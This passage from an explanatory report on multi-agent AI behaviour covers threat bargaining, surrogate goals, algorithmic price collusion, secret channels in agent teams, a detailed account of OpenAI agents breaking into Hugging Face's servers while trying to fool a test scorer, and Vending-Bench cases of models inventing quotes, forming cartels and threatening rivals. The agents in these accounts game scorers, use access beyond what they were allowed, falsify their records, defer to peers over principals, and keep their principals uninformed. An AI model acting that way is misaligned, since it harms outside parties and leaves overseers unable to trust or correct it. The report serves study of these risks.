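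This problem would disappear if zero-determinant players could recognise each other, cooperate among themselves and exploit everyone else. In Adami and Hintze's example, such a group drives out unconditional defectors once it makes up more than 20% of the population. If the opponents can also recognise each other, cooperate among themselves and defect against the group, the group must make up more than 69%. The advantage is therefore likely to be temporary. Copies of an AI model might recognise each other more easily than most agents can, but rivals could try to imitate whatever sign they use.

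Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion lasts within a single population only if that population is very small, with about ten members or fewer in their simulations. In larger populations, extorters can promote cooperation. They do as well against defectors as unconditional defectors do, so they can spread by chance through a population of defectors, and the win-stay, lose-shift strategy then replaces them.

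Extorters do much better when they and their victims belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extorters then never have to face each other. They gain most when the other population adapts faster. In one of Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, the slower population learned to extort and took more than 90% of the surplus. Learning slowly helped because a fast learner would have been tempted to exploit its cooperative victims completely, which would have ended their cooperation. An AI model that stays the same for months might be on the slower side if its trading partners adjust every day.

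In evolving populations, generous strategies spread more easily than extortionate ones. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied generous zero-determinant strategies, which punish defection only mildly. A player using one either shares the full benefit of mutual cooperation or scores less than its partner. Two generous players cooperate fully with each other. In simulated populations of 100, strategies evolved from extortion to generosity. When they allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

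These results assume that agents mix freely and copy successful strategies. A principal may not care whether its agent's strategy spreads, as long as the strategy earns more this year. The simulations also don't show how people respond to extortion, and experiments on this have had conflicting results.

*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier experiment in which people cooperated with extortionate programs only half as often as with generous ones, so generosity earned the programs more. The published version, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reports the opposite result for long games in which people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may refuse a bad deal from another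 person out of anger, but accept it from a machine they don't expect to influence. If so, AI agents could be unusually effective at extortion.

### When a threat is credible

The extorter in the prisoner's dilemma punishes its victim as part of ordinary play, whereas a threatener announces a separate harm that it would otherwise have no reason to cause. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraudulent company, ScamCo, that threatens to spread damaging rumours about David's restaurant unless he pays for a listing in its directory.

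Suppose the listing costs David 40, and the rumours would cost David 60 and ScamCo 10. If David refuses, spreading the rumours would gain ScamCo nothing and cost it 10. David can therefore ignore the threat if he knows that ScamCo cares only about its own payoff in this one encounter.

The threat becomes credible if ScamCo has a reason to carry it out after David refuses. One possible reason is spite. If α is above 1/6, ScamCo values David's loss of 60 more than the 10 it pays to cause it. ScamCo may also want to show future victims that it carries out its threats. Or it may have committed itself, for example by using a program that spreads the rumours automatically unless David pays. Paying is cheaper for David than refusing once he thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that ScamCo will act.

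If David pays, ScamCo gains the 40 points he loses. If he refuses and ScamCo carries out its threat, they lose 70 points in total. Research on threats therefore concentrates on those that are carried out. Successful threats still do harm, because they take money from victims and encourage more threats.

Two well-informed agents would rarely reach the destructive outcome, because ScamCo wouldn't threaten someone who was certain to refuse. But if ScamCo doesn't know who will refuse, it can profit by threatening everyone and always following through. It gains 40 points from each victim who pays and loses 10 on each who refuses, so it profits as long as fewer than 80% refuse. If half refuse, ScamCo gains an average of 15 points per threat and the victim loses an average of 50, a combined loss of 35.

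David could also commit never to pay. If ScamCo learns of this in time and believes it, it has no reason to threaten him. But if ScamCo has already committed to carrying out its threat, David's commitment guarantees the worst outcome for both of them. Each side therefore wants to commit first.

### Commitment races

AI agents may be able to make commitments that people can't. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests in its research agenda that an AI system could hand a negotiation to another agent whose instructions the other side can inspect. This could help agents cooperate, but it could also lock them into incompatible demands. Suppose two systems want the same resource and each can irrevocably instruct its agent to demand 60% of it. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before finding out that their demands add up to 120%.

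To see how often this might happen, suppose the resource is worth 100. If neither system commits, they split it equally. If one commits to a demand, the other takes what is left, and if both commit, they fight and get nothing. When the demand is 60 and the other side commits with probability *p*, committing yields an average of 60(1 − *p*), while waiting yields 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*), so committing is better if *p* is below 0.2. In the equilibrium where both systems behave alike, each commits 20% of the time, and they fight in 4% of cases.

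| Demand | How often each commits | How often both commit | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Larger demands are more tempting, so collisions are more common. In other equilibria, one agent always commits and the other always gives way. By visibly committing first, an agent can choose the equilibrium that favours it. This creates a race in which both agents may commit before working out what the other would accept or whether there is a safer way to bargain.

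Committing to 60% unless the other side has made an incompatible commitment can avoid this conflict, but it can also be exploited. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a rival who sees the condition can respond with a high demand of its own. An agent that foresees this may prefer to commit unconditionally. Faster verification would help, because an agent that can see its rival's commitment before making its own has no reason to make an incompatible one.

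### Surrogate goals

David would be better off if ScamCo could pressure him only with threats that wouldn't hurt him if carried out. Suppose David lets an AI agent negotiate for him and gives it an additional goal, called a surrogate goal, of preventing ScamCo from burning its own money. The agent gives preventing ScamCo from burning 10 points the same weight as preventing it from spending 10 points on rumours. ScamCo can now threaten to burn 10 points instead. Burning the points would cost ScamCo the same as spreading rumours, and the threat is just as likely to make David's agent pay.

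| | ScamCo threatens rumours | ScamCo threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| **David's agent pays** | ScamCo +40, David −40 | ScamCo +40, David −40 |
| **David's agent refuses** | ScamCo −10, David −60 | ScamCo −10, David 0 |

If the agent refuses half the time, David's average loss falls from 50 to 20, while ScamCo still earns 15. Since ScamCo does equally well with either threat, it has no reason to object, but also no reason to switch threats. The agent can give it a reason to switch by paying slightly more often when ScamCo threatens to burn money, or slightly less often when it threatens to spread rumours.

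A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as without it, however they would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who have representatives play a game for them. By default, each person tells their representative to play as well as possible. The people can instead agree to rule out some strategies and to have their representatives value outcomes differently than the people themselves do.

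The improvement is "safe" because nobody has to predict how the representatives will play. David only has to assume that his agent will treat the two threats alike because they present it with the same choice. He doesn't need to know how often his agent will pay or what a fair payment would be. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) develops this kind of reasoning, which uses assumptions about how the results of different games are related instead of predictions about which equilibrium the players will reach.

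Safe Pareto improvements can also make an actual conflict less destructive. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two systems, A and B, negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Without changing these demands, both could agree in advance that if the negotiation fails, they will fight without the device. They could go further and accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

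### Objections to surrogate goals

Surrogate goals don't stop threats. ScamCo still gets its money whenever David's agent pays, and David might prefer an agent that never pays anyone. Oesterheld and colleagues answer that a surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, so the threatener has no reason to resist it. This is useful in practice, but uncomfortable when the threatener is a fraud.

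A surrogate goal also works only if the threatener believes the agent has it. David will lose nothing if ScamCo burns its own money, so ScamCo may suspect that his agent is only pretending to care. If it does, it will go back to threatening to spread rumours. Proving that an AI agent has a certain goal would require some way for outsiders to inspect the agent.

Protection from the worst outcome can also lead agents to bargain harder, just as insurance can make people careless. If David knows in advance that refusing won't hurt him, he may tell his agent to refuse more often, which removes ScamCo's reason to use the surrogate threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two rules against this. One would require an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. The other would require the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that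 its counterpart would not take part. Researchers have not settled which rule is needed. Under either rule, David should probably give his agent the surrogate goal before anyone decides how firmly to bargain.

It's also unclear why agents would choose a safe Pareto improvement over other strategies. An improvement on David's original plan may still be worse for him than a different plan. The parties may also disagree about which of several improvements to use, which brings back the original bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly answers these objections. It studies agents that can read each other's decision procedures and renegotiate when their demands clash. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to renegotiate, and none ends up worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand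 in full.

However, one of those assumptions is that each agent can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, which is much harder than observing what it did. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check only afterwards. Some safe Pareto improvements are still possible with these commitments, but in some settings it is computationally hard to determine whether one exists.

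Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. This rule would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anyone. An exception for such emergencies would fix this, but it would also give a misaligned system an excuse to change its values.

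### Threats against language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can act on a surrogate goal. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios like David's, and the researchers corrected them. Each scenario had three versions: a real threat, a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend the money baking pineapple pizzas. The model decided whether to give in, usually 20 times per scenario.

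Before the main experiment, the researchers unexpectedly found that some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. They suggest that the second habit arises because the text these models learned from rarely includes threats that don't matter to the target. An agent with this habit would be easy to exploit, because a threatener could make whichever threat took the least effort. The researchers had to change the prompts to get more varied responses to real threats and fewer concessions to pointless ones, so their results don't show how the models would respond to threats by default.

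The researchers tried several ways of giving the models a surrogate goal. The simplest was to explain the idea in the prompt. Another was to train the model further on examples (fine-tuning). The third split the job into three steps, each with a fresh prompt. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the threat as the corresponding real one, then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. In a variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

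Fine-tuning came closest to making models treat both kinds of threat alike, and the three-step method did almost as well. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked much worse. The methods were meant to change only how models respond to threats, and the three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models.

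These results are encouraging about the target's side of the bargain, but they come from models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 (fine-tuned in April 2024), GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The scenarios also allowed the target only to give in or refuse. A real target might fight back, for example by running advertisements to counter the rumours, and it isn't obvious what the matching response to a money-burning threat would be.

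More importantly, the threats came from written scenarios, so no agent had to decide whether to switch from rumours to burning money. Whether a surrogate goal would protect anyone depends on that decision. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. So far it has the impression, which it calls anecdotal, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material.

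## Collusion against outsiders

Agents that keep promises, share what they know and make sacrifices for one another rarely get stuck in mutual defection. The same habits can make them dangerous to outsiders, because together they can break rules that none of them could break alone.

Collusion is cooperation that outsiders do not want. It is explicit if the agents communicate and agree on what to do, and tacit if they get the same result without an agreement because each expects the others to respond to its choices. The difference matters in law because competition authorities usually need evidence of an agreement, or at least of some contact between firms.

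### How prices can match without an agreement

Suppose two sellers offer the same item, which costs them 10 per unit. Every day, 100 customers each buy one from whichever seller is cheaper, as long as the price is no more than 20. If the prices are equal, each seller gets half the customers. At a price of 20, each makes a profit of 50 × 10 = 500 a day. A seller that drops its price to 19.99 gets all the customers and makes 999. If the sellers competed for only one day, each would undercut the other until the price was close to 10. Economists call this price competition a Bertrand game.

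Now suppose each seller's software tracks the other's price and matches any cut before customers notice it. A cut from 20 to 19 then attracts no new customers, and the seller's earnings fall from 500 to 450. A price above 20 attracts no customers. Neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price, so a price of 20 is an equilibrium, even though the sellers have never exchanged a message.

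If matching takes a day, simple matching no longer works. A one-penny cut brings in an extra 499 on the first day and costs only half a point a day after that. To keep prices high, the sellers need a harsher response, such as going back to prices near 10 for good. With *n* sellers, each earns 1000/*n* a day at the high price, and a seller that undercuts the others gets almost 1000 once and then nothing. Keeping the price high is at least as good if

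(1000/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1000, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Software that changes prices every day or minute meets it easily, because the next round is so close that δ is almost 1. But low prices are also an equilibrium, so only experiments can show which equilibrium AI agents tend to reach.

### Pricing experiments

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that simple learning programs can discover tacit collusion by trial and error. The programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This response suggests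 that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and had not simply failed to learn how to compete.

Language models don't need a long period of trial and error to arrive at collusive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents running on GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went.

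In August 2026 Anthropic reported a Bertrand game with newer agents. Three to eight agents with the same costs sold goods, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. By round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

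When the agents had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an agreement. Sellers with identical costs also charge identical prices when they compete hard, and copies of one model might choose the same price without responding to each other. Anthropic does not report how far the prices were above cost. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would show whether the others were punishing cuts.

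### Secret channels in cooperative teams

Agents can also collude inside a team that is supposed to have a single goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated workplaces where agents scheduled meetings, divided up software tasks or transferred hospital patients. Each agent made some of the decisions, and the team's score was the sum of its members' scores. Two of the agents then received a private channel.

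To detect collusion in the agents' actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, meaning how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if its average regret was lower than the other agents'. A separate language model read the messages and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed when they got the private channel.

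| | Pair's advantage rose | Collusion rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Instructed to maximise the pair's own score | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude even without being asked. The count of 11 out of 19 models is weak support for this, because if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The chance of 15 or more rising is only about 1%, so the instruction to favour the pair clearly had an effect. In one example without the instruction, an agent privately told its partner which task it was taking so that they could "avoid duplicates", which sounds like ordinary teamwork. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another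 way to talk.

The agents' messages did not reliably predict their actions. Across models, the collusion rating and the pair's advantage had a slight negative correlation, and agents often planned to collude but then chose actions that weren't collusive. The researchers call this "collusion on paper". A monitor that read only the messages would raise false alarms about these agents and miss others that gained an advantage while their messages seemed innocent.

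A principal who watches only overall results can miss collusion too. In the hospital, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage when told to favour themselves, while the hospital's overall regret stayed at its normal level of 0.04 to 0.09. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly. But these tests were easier than real monitoring because the researchers already knew which agents might be colluding.

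### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents formed without anyone's permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and records of their reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

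OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this service to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

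The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some thought data stored at Hugging Face might help. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, others joined in, and about 700 took part in total.

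According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped running, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July.

The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

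### How the agents divided the work

Nobody assigned the group a leader. The agent that started the message board was running out of budget, and about ten hours later a new agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left. The older agent sent it a file of notes. The new agent, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, then became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

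Different agents led as the work changed. PHASEONE[big] played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face. One of the attack's main coordinators was the first agent to run code on the company's servers. Authority seems to have gone to whichever agents had the budget, the notes or a recent success.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. They marked a message HOLD to ask the others to wait, and VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It announced a countdown and restored the file when no veto came. The owner later thanked it. After a case of mistaken identity and worries about impersonation, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

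These rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. A group can evidently do serious harm even when it is quite badly organised.

### Why agents joined and took risks

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could give more than one reason.

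| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
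| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but the gap between 97 and 21 is large. Most of the agents apparently joined because they expected the attack to help with their own tasks. None of the reasons was a wish to harm Hugging Face, so the group was collusive but not malicious, as this report uses those terms.

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others objected only to particular actions. For example, one agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, mainly to mislead the automated scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified passages.

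Once in the group, the agents usually shared their discoveries freely, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free-riding. The same cooperation that would be desirable in a public goods game made this group more dangerous.

Some agents went further and ran experiments that could end their own run or ruin their chance of passing. Their choices make sense even if they cared only a little about the others. Suppose an experiment would raise each of 500 other agents' chances of success by a tenth of a percentage point, for an expected gain of half a success. An agent with a 50% chance of passing its own task would give up that chance only if it valued another agent's success at least as much as its own, but an agent with a 1% chance would need to value it only a fiftieth as much.

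PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters who looked for agents with little to lose, especially those with little budget left. Many agents also called themselves "poisoned" because they had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. One such agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It decided to go ahead after another agent told it the results would "save hundreds" and asked it to keep its promise. The "poisoned" agents were giving up more than they realised, since the scorer would have accepted their flags.

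Not every agent volunteered. One agent prepared to run a kind of experiment that it had been the first to propose, but cancelled it a few minutes before submitting its answer, after estimating that the risk to its own task was greater than the likely benefit.

### Competing explanations

Whether an agent got involved depended a lot on whether its task was impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI reports that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. During training, the main model had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions, and it had come to attempt this more often. Pursuit of reward can explain why the agents looked for ways to cheat, but it is a weaker explanation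 of why some of them gave up their own chances to help others.

Training to work with other agents might explain that. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI considers training under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, an important cause of the agents' deference. OpenAI's technical report claims only that agents trained to use an official collaboration tool also learned to collaborate through improvised channels. Only a quarter of the agents that joined in the busiest hour had a direct assignment among their reasons, so deference to a coordinator was probably not the main reason for joining. It may have mattered more in the risky experiments. One agent wrote: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

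Peer influence is easy to see in individual cases. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised that it wasn't authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes, and the first agent carried on as if it now had permission. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part in it.

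That figure overstates how persuasive the group was. Anderson points out that agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easy to persuade. They were also nearly all copies of one model facing the same problem, so they might have made the same choice after reading about the break-in, regardless of what the others did.

These explanations are largely compatible. Impossible tasks led the agents to the board, where they picked up new abilities and excuses. Training in collaboration may have made them quick to share work and accept orders. How much each factor contributed is unclear, because nobody has rerun the test with solvable tasks or without messages from peers. Wijk and colleagues could not have done so, since OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI later found in a test that its usual product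 instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, so the behaviour depends heavily on the agents' circumstances.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their evidence. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They worry that it made the group look better coordinated or better intentioned than it was. They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Their remit did not include the causes in training or anything after 13 July, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

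The incident does not seem to be unique. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a volunteer-run German wiki, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's shared answers to their tasks. According to collusion.wiki, these agents were probably a separate group. Anderson cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs.

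### Why good conduct may not carry over to a group

Sharing lets a whole group of agents use one agent's rare mistake. At Hugging Face, for example, one agent found working passwords and posted them for everyone. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a dangerous method and posting it. In a group of 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Tests of single agents could easily miss a behaviour that rare.

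The same arithmetic should also help the people in charge, because a single report to a human could expose the whole group. Even an independent 1% chance of reporting per agent would have made at least one report almost certain. Yet Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered reporting to a human, and none that did. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead. Copies of a model don't provide many independent chances of a warning if they share a reason for keeping quiet.

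A harmful project can also consist of steps that look harmless. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide a spying campaign into innocent-looking tasks for other Claude agents. An agent that refuses every openly harmful request may still carry out such a task, and a monitor that checks each agent separately may detect nothing wrong. Such a monitor may also detect nothing wrong in the pricing game, where each seller may be doing exactly what its principal wants.

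An agent is corrigible if it lets its principals correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. A simple example, which is not theirs, shows how this could happen. Three agents share a list of jobs, and each takes any unclaimed job it finds. When an operator tells an agent to stop, it stops immediately and puts its unfinished job back on the list. If the operator stops the first agent, the second picks up its job. If the operator then restarts the first and stops the second, the job moves again. Every agent has obeyed every order, but the job continues until the operator stops all three together or deletes it from the list.

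The OpenAI agents passed on their work in a similar way when their budgets ran out. Deleting their shared record also stopped them only briefly. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the software service and unknowingly erased an earlier message board. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had built a new board by the next evening.

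## Where uncooperative agents come from

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and nobody had asked them to harm anyone. Other agents do harm because a principal orders it, because training rewarded something similar, or because a stranger has taken control of them. Prevention depends on the cause. Retraining might fix a model that lies unprompted, but it won't stop a criminal from giving a model orders, which requires action against the criminal, such as arrest.

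### Orders from a principal

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude agents for a spying campaign. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion.

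This route doesn't require any fault in the model's goals, because the model only has to follow instructions. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so a more reliable agent would have served the group better.

Developers try to prevent such misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model cooperated with misuse less than any other the company tested. But refusals are a weaker defence for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Anderson considers these models highly vulnerable because their safeguards depend on refusals.

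A principal can also cause trouble without breaking any law by telling its agent to be selfish, as in Willis and colleagues' public goods game.

### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a scorer grades the attempts. Training then makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If lying to a supplier raises the score, the model learns to lie, even if its developer never wanted that. How a model learns to treat other agents therefore depends on how their results affect its reward.

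In competitive training, each agent is rewarded for succeeding against its rivals. Anderson expects this to encourage conflict, exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. Training an agent to hold on to its goal when rivals try to manipulate it may also make it hold on to that goal when its principal tries to correct it.

Agents that work together can face similar incentives if the trainer rewards each one for its apparent contribution. Suppose two agents, A and B, have each contributed 5 points to a shared job and have an hour left. Each can either do more work, which adds 1 point to its own contribution, or make some of its partner's work look like its own, which moves 1.5 points of credit from its partner to itself. Their rewards are as follows, with A's first.

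| | B works | B claims credit |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 6, 6 | 4.5, 6.5 |
| **A claims credit** | 6.5, 4.5 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so training would push both agents towards claiming credit unless the scorer could detect false claims. Anderson adds that agents might learn to obscure their work so that others can't steal it.

Rewarding both agents with the team's total turns this into a common-interest game, in which working is always better. But fully cooperative training, such as OpenAI's training of subagents to work under an orchestrator, may make agents too willing to drop their own task for one a group assigns. Limits on time and message length could also teach agents to write in a shorthand that people find hard to monitor.

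Anderson would find unauthorised cooperation less worrying if subagent training explained most of it, because a developer could change that training. Such cooperation would be harder to prevent if models had learned from many different tasks that coordinating with others is useful.

Adding a second model to penalise bad conduct doesn't necessarily fix the incentives. If undetected lying or claiming undeserved credit still earns a high reward, training also favours doing it more subtly.

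### Vending-Bench Arena

The best evidence about competitive training comes from Vending-Bench, a simulated business contest built by the AI testing company Andon Labs. An agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to TechFeed, the agent starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored only on its final bank balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

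The instructions encourage ruthlessness by telling the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, adds that the Arena prompt in that model's test threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that other distributors were offering much lower prices, when it had invented those offers. The model also organised a price cartel with a rival that ran on GPT-5.2. Opus 4.7 also invented quotes, and it paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. Anderson writes that Claude also threatened rivals in the Arena.

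According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and the misconduct largely stopped. The new model also did worse in business, falling for scams more often and negotiating worse deals with other agents.

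Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels, though it showed no deception or power-seeking of the kind seen in earlier models. Anderson's statement that the behaviours disappeared is therefore not quite true of cartels. The comparison also can't show which part of the training caused the behaviours, because Anthropic removed the business lessons and the lessons in resisting adversaries together. Opus 4.8 probably differed from its predecessor in other ways too.

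Some of the misconduct came back with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to control a rival's prices by making the rival dependent on it for supplies. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time if the two models were equally prone to collusion. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but it proposed coordination more than twice as often per email.

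This relapse could mean that other kinds of training produce the same behaviour, or that Fable 5's training included something similar to what Anthropic had removed from Opus 4.8. It's also unclear how far the behaviour would carry over to a real business. Fable 5 sometimes justified its choices by saying the customers were simulated. But it had earlier called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and then considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect misconduct rather than on how much harm it would do.

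Agents that misbehaved didn't reliably win the Arena. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 took part in some cartels, but it quoted suppliers real prices and refunded every customer, and it still beat Opus 4.7. A habit that training rewarded may therefore persist in a contest where it brings no advantage. In the version without rivals, however, Opus 4.7 earned more than Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, so hard bargaining may have raised its earnings there.

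A later contest suggests that a good result in a general alignment test doesn't rule out collusion. Anthropic's automated audit rated Opus 5 the company's most aligned model so far. But Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices after learning that they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon defected from the cartel by selling below it, which was good for customers. TechFeed reports that Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000.

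### Human examples and narrow bad training

Models can also learn bad conduct from examples, including the human writing that developers first train them on. Inventing a quote from a rival supplier is a familiar human bargaining trick, so a model could have learned it from text. It could also have learned it from rewards, or from both, and its behaviour in the Arena doesn't show which.

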